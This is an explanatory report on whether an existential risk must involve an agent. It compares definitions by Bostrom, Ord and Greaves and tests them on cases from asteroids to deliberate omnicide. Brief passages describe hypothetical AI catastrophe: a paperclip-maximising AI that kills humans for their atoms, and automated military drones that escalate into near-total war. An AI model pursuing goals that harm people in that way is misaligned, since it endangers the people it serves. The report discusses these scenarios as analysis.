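# Does an Existential Risk Need an Agent? Impersonal Catastrophe and the Definition of Existential Risk

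## What the question asks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. The definition includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. The philosopher John Leslie wrote an early book on the subject in 1996. A field of study developed in the early 2000s, much of it based on definitions by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and, later, Toby Ord. Its researchers study dangers as different as asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence.

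Some of these dangers come from people who intend harm, such as a terrorist who releases a pathogen to kill people. Climate change is mostly a side effect of people travelling and using electricity. Politicians and journalists call both terrorism and climate change "existential threats", which raises the question of whether a risk must involve an agent, perhaps even a malicious one, to count as existential.

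### How people use the phrase

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, amid rumours that al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction, Dick Cheney, Tony Blair and Condoleezza Rice all used the word "existential" about terrorism. The Australian news site Crikey recalled this when the politician George Brandis said on radio that Islamic State "represents or seeks to be an existential threat to us". By 2020 the phrase was common in discussion of climate change. Osaka and Yoder (2020), in *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an ‘existential threat’?*, found Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg all using it on the campaign trail. When Kamala Harris did the same in that October's vice-presidential debate, dictionary lookups of "existential" rose by 8,000 per cent, according to Merriam-Webster's *Trending* (2020). Brandis's verb "seeks" could not apply in these later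 remarks, because the climate has no intentions.

What do the speakers mean? Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave two readings in MIT Climate Portal's *Why do some people call climate change an “existential threat”?*, published in July 2021. On the literal reading, climate change threatens the survival of the species. Setiya had in mind the worst-case models, with warming of 4 degrees Celsius or more by 2100, and he saw "a genuine possibility" of temperatures at which human life could not continue. On the looser reading, climate change threatens ways of life. The Inuit have a culture built around cold and ice, and the ice is going; people on low-lying islands may lose their homelands to the sea. Setiya expects losses like these whether or not warming ever comes near the range that threatens extinction. (He also mentions a sense closer to existentialist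 philosophy, in which climate change unsettles people's view of their place in the cosmos.)

A threat can be existential on one reading and not on the other. In MIT Climate Portal's *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023), Adam Schlosser, a climate scientist at MIT, put the chance of extinction at "very low, if not zero". In the same interview, he called sea-level rise an existential threat to island nations. He therefore agrees with Setiya about ways of life, though not about survival.

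The researchers' term is wider than the survival reading, because it includes a humanity that lives on with its prospects permanently ruined. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called this an abuse of the phrase in Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?* He argued that people who live on in a diminished state have not lost their existence. The researchers' term is also narrower than Setiya's looser reading, because the end of a culture, though a grave and permanent loss to its people, could leave most of humanity's future open.

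These disputes are about whose existence is at stake and how much of it would be lost, not about blame. In *Existential threat*, Wordsworth (2015) collected two remarks about Islamist terrorism. The journalist Max Hastings had written that the terrorists posed no existential threat of the kind Hitler's Germany did, while a letter writer in *The Times* called their ideology an existential threat to Islam itself. Both writers took the terrorists' malice for granted, but they had different targets in mind and were considering what the terrorists had the power to destroy.

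### Risk, agency and intention

The word "risk" is itself ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings, three of which matter here. A risk can be an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of one (smoking is a health risk), or its probability (a smoker's risk of an early death from smoking is about 50 per cent). "Climate change is an existential risk" uses the word for a cause, while "the existential risk this century is small" uses it for a probability. Someone who takes "risk" to mean a cause will expect "existential" to describe that cause, and may look for a feature of the cause that makes it existential, such as a will to destroy.

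It is safer to distinguish the outcome from its source. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The chapter *Existential Change* similarly warns that many researchers confuse existential risk with the events that could be existential catastrophes, and so treat a question of likelihood as a yes-or-no question.

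This report uses "agent" as Torres (2016) defines it in *Agential Risks*, to mean any entity able to choose its own actions, "independent of its material substrate". A machine could therefore be an agent, as a person could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also covers a much wider usage, in which anything that changes something else is an agent, including an asteroid or a strong acid. That usage would make the question trivial, because every catastrophe has a cause. Philosophers usually keep "agency" for beings that act intentionally, and Torres's definition fits this narrower usage.

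People can do several things at once and intend only some of them. In the encyclopedia's example, a householder turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. On one influential view, this is a single event that is intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. A commuter who drives to work likewise intends the journey but not the small amount of warming it causes.

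The warming is a side effect, a result of an agent's actions that is not part of what the agent is trying to achieve. Side effects can be foreseeable, and even certain. A commuter who knows the climate science still does not drive in order to heat the planet. Negligence is failing to guard against a harm when one could and should have done so. The negligent person need not want the harm, and often never thought of it.

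Malice is wanting harm for its own sake, which is narrower than intending harm. A general who bombs a city to end a war intends the deaths as a means, and if the enemy surrendered first, he would gladly call off the raid. A malicious person in his position would be disappointed. According to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), the parties to a conflict usually cause harm on purpose, but for the sake of something else. Whether an existential risk needs an agent is therefore a separate question from whether it needs malice, since agents often cause harm without malice.

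A catastrophe is impersonal if no agent aims at it. The philosopher Derek Parfit used "impersonal" for an unrelated idea, that an outcome can be good or bad without being good or bad for anyone. People who hold the person-affecting view, described in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, reject that idea.

### Six cases

The table below orders the cases from no agency to a great deal of it, based on how close the catastrophe is to something an agent is trying to do. This order doesn't track the number of people involved, since billions contribute to climate change and a single person might be enough to release a pathogen. We assume in each case that the damage is bad enough to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, though the likelihood of that differs enormously between cases.

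| Case | Who acts | What they want | Class in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid impact | Nobody | Nothing | Natural risk |
| Climate change | Billions of people, with their firms and governments | Energy, transport, food, profit | Latent or commons risk |
| A pathogen escaping from a laboratory | A small group of researchers | Knowledge, perhaps a vaccine | Accident risk |
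| A war produced by an arms race that neither side wants | Rival states | Security against each other | Conflict risk |
| A powerful AI indifferent to humans | The AI, and before it its developers | Some goal unrelated to human welfare | Unseen risk |
| A person who wants everyone dead | One person or a small group | Human extinction | Malicious risk |

The classes in the last column depend on how many people it takes to set off the harm and whether those people fail to foresee it, foresee it without intending it, or intend it. These are respectively called unseen, accident and malicious risks when few people are involved, and latent, commons and conflict risks when many are. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors put the border between few and many at roughly a hundred thousand to a million people, and admit that it is not sharp.

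Even an asteroid impact could involve some human agency, because a spacecraft might one day deflect the asteroid. If a government saw it coming and did nothing, people would bear some responsibility for the impact, even though they had not aimed the asteroid at the Earth.

Climate change has two entries in the last column because the same physical process can fall into either class, depending on how much of the harm people foresee. For many decades, people burned fossil fuels at scale without realising that this changed the climate, so the danger was latent. People now know this and still burn them, each leaving most of the harm to others, which makes it a commons risk. Part of the danger is still latent if the climate turns out to be far more sensitive than expected.

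A laboratory accident can be traced to a few identifiable people. Torres mentions a US Centers for Disease Control laboratory that accidentally contaminated a fairly mild flu sample with a dangerous strain of H5N1 bird flu, and reports that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may have originated in a laboratory mistake in the 1970s. An investigator could perhaps name the person who made such a mistake, but that person would not have wanted a pandemic any more than anyone else.

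The arms race is harder to classify. Each state arms because the other does, though both would be better off with a settlement that they fail to reach. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine rival governments that programme "red lines" into fleets of military drones. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another line, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. The war eventually kills almost everybody. Critch and Tsimerman class this as intentional killing, borrowing the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer's intent towards one victim extends to others who die as collateral damage. This is a reasonable way to assign guilt, but it does not show that anyone aimed to end humanity. Nobody in their story did, so the catastrophe is impersonal even though people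 in it were trying to kill one another. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would count a nuclear war that began with a faulty warning system as an accident instead.

Torres's example of an indifferent AI is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses human bodies for their atoms. This is a borderline case of impersonal catastrophe. The machine is an agent by Torres's definition because it chooses its actions, but it bears nobody ill will. Its victims die as a means if it needs their bodies, and as a side effect if it needs only the land they live on.

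It also shows how much the classification of a risk depends on whom one counts as an agent. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors list advanced AI among the unseen risks because the people they count, the developers, did not know what they were making. Torres counts the machine. *TASRA* (2023), by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sorts AI risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether the actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. In the case of the paperclip machine, one could defensibly attribute the harm to the developers' actions or to the machine's.

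The person who wants everyone dead is the only one of the six whose goal is the catastrophe itself. Torres requires such a person to want every other human to die and to put no value on their own survival. That excludes nearly all governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it.

### Three questions

Someone who asks whether an existential risk needs an agent may be asking about definition, and whether a risk must come from an agent to count as existential. They may be asking about causation, and whether catastrophes on this scale ever happen without agents causing them. Or they may be asking about motivation, and whether people need to see a perpetrator before they will act.

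Suppose the escaped pathogen kills everyone. If existential risks are defined, as Torres holds, "by their consequences, not their probability or etiology" (etiology here means cause), then everyone's death is enough to make this an existential catastrophe, and the definition requires no agent, malicious or otherwise. Agents did help cause it, since somebody had to collect or engineer the microbe and somebody had to let it out. Torres's remark that engineered pandemics require engineers is true, but it is about what causes such pandemics, so it gives no reason to stop counting the asteroid as an existential risk.

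Whether people would have acted in time to stop the escape is a question about psychology and politics. Laboratory managers can tighten their procedures even when there is nobody to blame, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend safety norms and failsafe design for accidents of this kind. It is unclear whether the wider public would ignore a warning about accidents but demand action against a terrorist growing the same microbe. Answering that requires evidence about how people respond, which a definition of existential risk cannot provide.

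In practice, people easily confuse these questions. Schlosser suspects that some people call climate change an existential risk to humanity because they want others to pay attention. He sympathises but finds the language "a little distorted". On his account, they let a worry about motivating others decide how they define existential risk.

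## What the standard definitions say about causes

Torres's claim that consequences alone make a risk existential is easy to check, because most of the definitions in use fit in one sentence. Researchers have revised them several times since 2002, usually after someone thought of a case that the existing wording misclassified.

### The wordings

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, based his definition on a grid that sorts risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would suffer). People can recover from an "endurable" risk or learn to live with it, while a "terminal" one kills them or permanently ruins their prospects, as a lifetime in prison does for the prisoner. Bostrom's examples fill five of the grid's six cells.

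| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

The sixth cell holds the risks that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom uses "Earth-originating intelligent life" to mean humans and their successors of any species.

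Bostrom reworded the definition in 2013. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, quote the new version, which covers two kinds of risk. Either intelligent life from Earth might die out too early, or it might survive but suffer a "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. They test it on a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out exactly the sort of thing that people want to prevent. If it is one and humanity does escape, a loss that was classed as permanent turns out to be temporary.

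Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore replace potential with expected value, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of it. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose a good future was nearly certain before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 in 100. About 99 per cent of the expected value is then lost when the regime takes power, even if people later escape.

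Ord returned to the idea of potential in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition does not need to mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves has compared these wordings with several of her own. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sorts them by what humanity has to lose:

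- **Its existence.** The best version of this definition, she thinks, is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It misses the dictatorship.
- **Value.** An existential catastrophe is an event that in fact costs humanity most of the value of its future. This is a verdict of hindsight, so people living under a new dictatorship could never be sure that they had been through one.
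- **Expected value.** Here the verdict depends on what was probable, as in Cotton-Barratt and Ord.
- **Potential.** Greaves argues that this comes to the same thing as expected value once one says clearly what potential is. If it meant the best future that remains possible, nothing could ever destroy it, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation might restore humanity down to the last atom.

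Her own preferred definition uses expected value, and adds the condition that the loss of a large part of it must be permanent. She also writes a version of this as an inequality. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value supposing that the event C happens, and E(X) its expected value supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

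E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

where α is some large fraction. The bracket on the right is everything humanity has to lose, and the left-hand side is how much of it C would cost. If E is 100, E(X) is 0 and E(C) is 20, then C costs 80. That is enough if α is 50 per cent and not enough if α is 90 per cent, and Greaves regards both settings as reasonable.

"Supposing" has a technical sense here, which she calls counterfactual imaging. Supposing C includes what C would cause and leaves out what C would merely be evidence of. In her example, a world dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public finds out years later. The discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe took place when the regime became permanent.

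### Changing the cause

Comparing cases with the same outcome but different causes can show whether any of these definitions implicitly requires an agent. In each case, no humans are alive by 2100 and humanity has left no successors. An asteroid kills everyone in the first case, greenhouse emissions make the planet uninhabitable in the second, and a murderer releases an engineered virus in the third.

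The verdict is the same for all three versions under every definition above, because in each version humanity is extinct and has lost the same future and all its potential. The result also doesn't depend on choosing extinction as the outcome. Greaves's own examples of catastrophes that people survive include one that nobody aims at, extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. The others are a war or pandemic that leaves humanity at subsistence level for good, and a permanent world dictatorship.

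Bostrom's catalogue of sudden extinctions, which he calls "bangs", amounts to an early run of the same test. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is on the list, and so is accidental misuse. An engineered virus appears above a naturally occurring disease, and asteroids and runaway global warming come at the end. He ordered the list by rough probability, and he put the nanotechnology accident well below the attack because he thought that careful engineering could prevent accidents. The cause therefore affects a danger's place on the list but not whether it belongs there. (He does describe bangs as resulting from "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction". Since asteroids are on the list, "accident" must include things that nobody did.)

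Bostrom identifies the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk. Before the test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though none of them wanted that to happen. Physicists now know that it could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because a risk depends on what people at the time had reason to believe.

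Malice is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe either, if the definition requires permanence, as Greaves suggests it might. She describes a case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the total expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in torment. Then the sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants and life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, but requiring permanence would exclude the case. Greaves's reason for excluding it is that the dangers people really worry about don't take this form, and the sadist's intentions play no part in her reasoning.

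The cause does matter on one reading of "potential". Ord considers the idea that humanity's potential is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Imagine two populations, equally poor and equally sure to remain so, one because of exhausted soil and the other because of a regime run by human beings. If everyone behaved perfectly, rulers included, the second population would be free at once, but the first would be no better off. On this reading, only the first population has lost its potential. Such a definition would exclude some catastrophes because agents keep them going, which is the opposite of what an agent clause would do. Greaves rejects it for much this reason, arguing that permanent dictatorships are frightening because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy.

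She does allow that one could add a condition about the source of a catastrophe, for example that it come from badly managed new technology. This narrower definition would be more informative about the cases it covered, but it would cover fewer of them, excluding the asteroid. A laboratory leak could still qualify even if nobody intended any harm, so even this condition does not require a malicious agent.

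### Whose potential

Ord's definition does involve the agency of the victims. He explains that he defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity because humans are the only beings known to be "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument". They can look at the world and decide to do what is best, a capacity that vanishes if they fail. He adds that if humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include those too.

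The same cause can be an existential catastrophe or not, depending on its victims. An asteroid that kills every human being is an existential catastrophe. One that killed every whale and spared everyone else would be a terrible loss, but would leave humanity's potential largely intact. On Ord's account, part of what disappears with humanity is the ability to act for the sake of whales, so he is not claiming that only humans matter.

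Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a series of posts on Ord's book, takes the definition to mean the loss of humanity's potential "to cause morally valuable outcomes", where humanity includes its descendants. This differs from the loss of all potential for value in the universe, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans were gone, or might already exist elsewhere, and make good use of the space humans left. So an existential catastrophe could in theory turn out not to be so bad. The group accepts this oddity to keep to the established definitions.

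Greaves identifies the victims a little differently, by intelligence and sentience, though she does not apply these criteria strictly. She thinks that if machines without feelings replaced humanity and then created large numbers of beings with good lives, the replacement need not be a catastrophe.

### Where the definitions are loose

Critics have complained for years that these definitions are vague. If the vagueness concerned causes, the definitions might be read as requiring an agent.

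Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, examines Bostrom's 2002 definition almost word by word. Torres asks whether "intelligent life" would have survived if a volcanic winter killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees. A transhumanist, who wants technology to carry people beyond their present biology, would define "potential" differently from an anarcho-primitivist, who thinks life will flourish once people return to hunting and gathering, and no fact settles the disagreement. "Permanently" is awkward too, since a collapse would not count as permanent if civilisation recovered after a billion years.

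Torres also offers two counterexamples. In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. Anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of *Homo sapiens* has to call this a catastrophe. In the second, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity and colonise the cosmos. Bostrom's definition doesn't count this deliberate killing as an existential catastrophe, because the killers are themselves Earth-originating intelligent life, and they are thriving. Torres's revision specifies whose destruction matters, namely that of the present population or any future population that we care about, but it still doesn't restrict the cause.

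A simpler definition, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, is easier to use in public discussion. It is vague about how much of civilisation has to collapse and, like the others, doesn't specify a cause.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make the more political objection that the usual definitions carry the values of a small group. They call these values, a mixture of transhumanism, utilitarianism and concern for the very distant future, the techno-utopian approach. They point out that on Bostrom's account, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed it off. Ord tries to stay neutral by leaving it to a future "Long Reflection" to decide what humanity's potential is, but Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone can identify threats to that potential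 before then.

Cremer and Kemp also find the definitions too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. The definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable the catastrophe must be before anyone should take it seriously. They propose separating the study of what could kill people, or cause a global catastrophe, from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Researchers could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on what would make the future valuable. Cremer and Kemp don't expect this to remove values altogether, because they think risk analysis will always be partly subjective.

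The drawback of this remedy is that, among the definitions Greaves surveys, only those based on extinction use no evaluative language, and they leave out permanent tyranny. Still, Cremer and Kemp are probably right that people with very different values can agree about extinction more easily than about wasted potential.

These disputes are all about outcomes and victims, and each would arise in the same form whether the danger was a volcano or a terrorist. Cremer and Kemp come closest to discussing causes when they object to Ord's division of dangers into direct risks and indirect "risk factors". They argue that nobody understands societies and the Earth system well enough to draw the line. Their objection is about how one event leads to another, not about whether anyone intended the result.

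### An argument for leaving causes out

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves don't argue at any length that a definition ought to be neutral about causes. They write neutral definitions and move on. Their reasons for wanting the concept do suggest an argument, which one might reconstruct like this:

1. The purpose of the concept is to pick out the events that would be worst for humanity's future as a whole.
2. Nearly all of what makes these events so bad is the future they cut off.
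3. Two catastrophes with the same outcome cut off the same future, whatever caused them.
4. A concept should group together cases that are alike in the respect it exists to pick out.

It follows that the definition should treat the asteroid, the emissions and the murderer alike.

The first premise is close to Greaves's explicit statement that people discuss these possible events because they would be so bad. The conclusion would not follow if someone wanted the concept for a different purpose, such as deciding whom to deter or punish, and the fourth premise allows for this. A doctor is right to treat a broken leg the same way whether the patient fell or somebody pushed him, while the police are right to care a great deal about the difference, because they are trying to do different things.

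The second premise is the most open to challenge. Greaves accepts it for the standard examples. She writes that when people call early extinction an existential catastrophe, they are thinking mainly of effects across the whole future. According to Cremer and Kemp, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns holds instead that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born.

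If Finneron-Burns is right, it matters how the last people die, but the cause makes a difference here only because of the terror it produces. A long campaign of extermination would terrify everyone, while an asteroid that nobody saw coming would frighten no one. An asteroid that astronomers had tracked for ten years might cause as much terror as the campaign. Once the outcome includes what the victims go through, the third premise holds on her view too, and one can reach the same conclusion without valuing unborn people.

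### Is it worse to be killed by someone?

Most people think murder is worse than a fatal accident. A murderer's victims suffer a wrong as well as a loss, and perhaps for the same reason the murder of everyone would be worse than an asteroid impact that killed everyone.

Even if this is true, it shows only that the murderer's catastrophe is worse than the asteroid's, not that the asteroid's isn't existential. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and losing half of it is enough for an existential catastrophe. The asteroid causes a loss of 100. If being wronged adds 10, the murderer causes a loss of 110, and both are far above the threshold of 50. The objection would justify an agent clause only if losing the entire future were not bad enough by itself, and the comparison with murder doesn't support that claim.

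Near the threshold, though, the objection has some force. A disaster that destroys 45 units of value would fall short if it were an accident, but would qualify if malice added 10 to the loss. The definitions based on value permit this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever people care about, and Greaves notes that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count. So a person who regards injustice as a loss in its own right could apply their definitions unchanged and give different verdicts on an accident and an attack that killed the same number of people. Strictly speaking, these definitions are neutral about causes only if the values used to apply them are. This affects borderline cases, but it would never disqualify an asteroid that killed everybody.

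### The complaint about genocide

*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, raises a different objection to Bostrom's grid, which is that it makes genocide merely local and so, by definition, not an existential risk. The chapter also objects to Bostrom's remark that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others dread from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration.

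The remark about ripples is painful to read, even though Bostrom calls the same events tragic in the same sentence. But the complaint leaves out that genocide is in the terminal column of his grid. Bostrom mentions the annihilation of several Native American nations as an example, and he would not dispute that it was the end for them. Genocide is in the local row because of how many people it reaches, and it shares that row with a recession, which has no perpetrator. The disagreement is over whose existence is at stake, which is also what separates Setiya's two readings of "existential threat". Agreeing with the critics that "existential" should apply to the destruction of a people would not settle whether the destruction needs an agent.

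*Endgame Philosophy* has another argument that does depend on agents. It claims that genocides threaten the whole species because those who commit them "seek a permanent remaking of the human condition" by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. The chapter draws on Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature, and concludes that the logic of genocide is "extinctionary" even when the killing stops short of extinction.

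Here a change of cause would change the verdict. If an unplanned epidemic wiped out the same people that an army would otherwise have killed, their language and customs would be lost just as completely. But no one would have been trying to remake anything, so an argument from the perpetrators' aims would not apply. This is awkward for a chapter that relies on Whyte, because several of the hardships he lists, including species loss and economic collapse, can happen to a people without anyone intending their destruction.

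The argument works better as a warning about probability. A movement that wants to remake humanity might one day have the means to do so everywhere and permanently, and past genocides are evidence that some people would try. That is a good reason to study genocides more than the field has done, as the chapter recommends. It requires no change in the definition, because Bostrom already counts a stable, repressive world regime among the existential risks, while a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable in his sense because humanity could recover.

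### Does it have to be an event?

Emissions passed the cause-swapping test easily because the test assumed that everyone was already dead. A real process may take centuries to kill everyone, so small differences in wording between the definitions begin to matter. Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to an "adverse outcome" and Ord's to a "destruction", neither of which has to happen on a particular day. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, like Greaves, define an existential catastrophe as an event. If an event must have a date, a slow process might not qualify, and this requirement would be more likely to exclude side effects such as climate change than attacks.

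In a second post, Convergence Analysis addresses this question and observes that discussions of existential risk tend to focus on discrete, dramatic episodes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Yet Ord clearly means to include slower catastrophes, as Bostrom does with the gradual declines he calls "whimpers". Ord worries that, through climate change, people alive now might lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. He also compares a civilisation that permanently gives up technological progress to parents who choose not to educate their child, a decision that causes no suffering on the day it is made but may do lifelong damage.

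Even a slow catastrophe has a date if it passes a point of no return, whether or not anyone notices at the time. Processes with no such point are harder to deal with, and handling them requires knowing what can count as an event.

Greaves gives the example of someone who helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who is born in the next generation, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. If an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact brings about the loss of most of the future's value, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though perhaps harmless, since nobody could have known and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster.

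One way to avoid the strange result is to count only the losses that are part of the event itself. On this view, the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe because the deaths are part of what people mean by "the tsunami", whereas the dictatorship is not part of helping someone across the road. Greaves calls this the intrinsicality requirement and rejects it. Most of the loss in an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future, so the requirement would rule out the standard examples along with the road-crossing. A slow decline might meet it better than an asteroid impact would, since more of the damage happens while the decline is still going on. Greaves instead considers whether the loss was predictable, which is partly why she turns to expected value.

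A commuter's drive to work, like helping the stranger, is harmless in itself and makes almost no difference to the expected value of the future. Unlike the help, it has a small effect in a predictable direction, and billions of other journeys add to it. On this account, no single journey is an existential catastrophe. All of them together might be, if warming were severe enough, but only if we treat them as one event.

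A world could lose most of its potential without a catastrophe in any single year. If it loses 0.5 per cent of its remaining potential every year, it has 0.995 to the power *n* of its original potential left after *n* years, which is about 61 per cent after a century and 37 per cent after two. If losing half is enough for an existential catastrophe, this world reaches the threshold in year 139. If the threshold is 90 per cent, it takes 460 years. The largest annual loss is in the first year, when the world loses 0.5 per cent of its original potential.

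Whether the definitions cover a gradual decline depends on why it continues. If the whole decline became unavoidable in the first year, then most of the expected value was lost that year, and the loss has a date, as with Ord's point of no return. The harder case is a decline that people could halt at any time but never do. No single year makes the rest of the decline unavoidable, and each year only a little more value is lost.

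Here the result depends on how strictly one defines an event. In probability theory, any set of possible outcomes is an event, so "the decline goes on for 200 years" is one, and it satisfies Greaves's inequality if it would remove more than half of the expected value. But Greaves also remarks that a thicker notion of an event is natural. In that sense, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is a non-event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise say that people think more naturally in terms of events than non-events. Two centuries of failing to stop the decline seem more like a non-event.

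Sudden losses can go uncounted in the same way, so speed is not really the problem. Two disasters that each destroy 40 per cent of the remaining potential leave 36 per cent of the original, slightly less than the slow decline does, yet neither qualifies if the threshold is one half. Losses below the threshold can also matter a great deal. After a hundred years, the slow world has lost 39 per cent of its potential without an existential catastrophe. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, criticise the habit of treating futures as either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, and this world is between those extremes for its first century.

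Requiring an event could also make agents matter to the definition, even if nobody intended that. A poisoner who puts a small dose in his victim's tea every day for 200 days has committed one murder because a single plan connects the doses, but no such plan connects two hundred years of emissions. Someone who looks for a plan to decide where one event ends and another begins will therefore identify a catastrophe more readily when an agent planned it.

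One definition that Greaves considers avoids the problem by comparing two dates instead of identifying an event. An existential catastrophe occurs between the dates if the expected value at the later one has fallen by a large fraction of what humanity had to lose at the earlier one. The probabilities are objective chances, like a fair coin's chance of landing heads. Greaves leans against this definition because it requires choosing which science's chances to use, such as those of biology or politics. But it has a clear advantage for slow losses. If the threshold is one half, an existential catastrophe occurs over the 200 years of the harder version, though not in any single year, and nobody has to have planned it.

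## Arguments for requiring an agent

Someone who finds the standard definitions too broad could add an agent clause, a condition that a risk counts as existential only if an agent is its source. How much this changes depends on what the agent has to want or know:

1. The malice clause requires an agent that wants the catastrophe for its own sake.
2. The knowledge clause requires an agent that knows it is doing serious harm and carries on, whether or not it wants the harm.
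3. The causal clause requires only that some agent's action helped to bring the catastrophe about.

The clauses give very different results for the six opening cases.

| Case | Malice clause | Knowledge clause | Causal clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid impact | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Climate change | Excluded | Kept, now that people know what emissions do | Kept |
| A pathogen escaping from a laboratory | Excluded | Excluded | Kept |
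| A war produced by an arms race that neither side wants | Excluded | Kept | Kept |
| A powerful AI indifferent to humans | Excluded | Kept, if the machine knows what it is doing to people | Kept |
| A person who wants everyone dead | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The malice clause excludes five of the six cases, while the causal clause excludes only the asteroid. If a government's failure to deflect the asteroid counts as an action, the causal clause excludes none of them.

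The knowledge clause is hard to define because it has to specify what the agent must know. People who burn fossil fuels know that warming does harm, but hardly any of them know that it will end humanity, and it probably won't. If the clause required knowledge of the catastrophe itself, climate change would not qualify, and neither would the arms race, since the leaders on both sides expect to survive. If it required only knowledge that one's actions might do harm, the laboratory would qualify, because its staff know that microbes sometimes escape.

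None of the writers discussed below proposed that the definition of existential risk require an agent. They were writing about disarmament, terrorism or sociology, so this section reconstructs their arguments to support that requirement.

### Capability and intent

Defence analysts have a rule of thumb that a threat is capability multiplied by intent. A former analyst in the field, Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote:

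Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so the threat disappears if either is zero. He was writing about disarmament in the Cold War, when a state could make its rival feel safer by giving up either its weapons or its hostile plans. The formula also explains why American officials don't worry much about French nuclear missiles, since they see little hostile intent behind them.

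If a threat is scored by multiplying capability by intent, an asteroid scores zero because it has enormous destructive capability but no intent. So if existential risks are a kind of threat, and threats require intent, an asteroid isn't an existential risk. Climate change and the laboratory leak are excluded for the same reason. This argument supports something close to the malice clause, though it would also count a state that intended mass killing as a means to victory.

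Singer's formula, however, describes how one government perceives another. Intent belongs in the formula because someone has to decide to launch a missile, so estimating the chance of a launch requires estimating what the people in charge want. Astronomers estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the asteroid's orbit. Both are estimates of probability, and intent is only one of the things that can determine a probability.

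Suppose a stored virus would kill a billion people if it got out. The expected number of deaths is 10 million whether there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile government will release it or a 1 per cent chance that it will leak through a faulty air filter. Applied literally, the formula would give the leak a score of zero, which no competent laboratory manager would accept.

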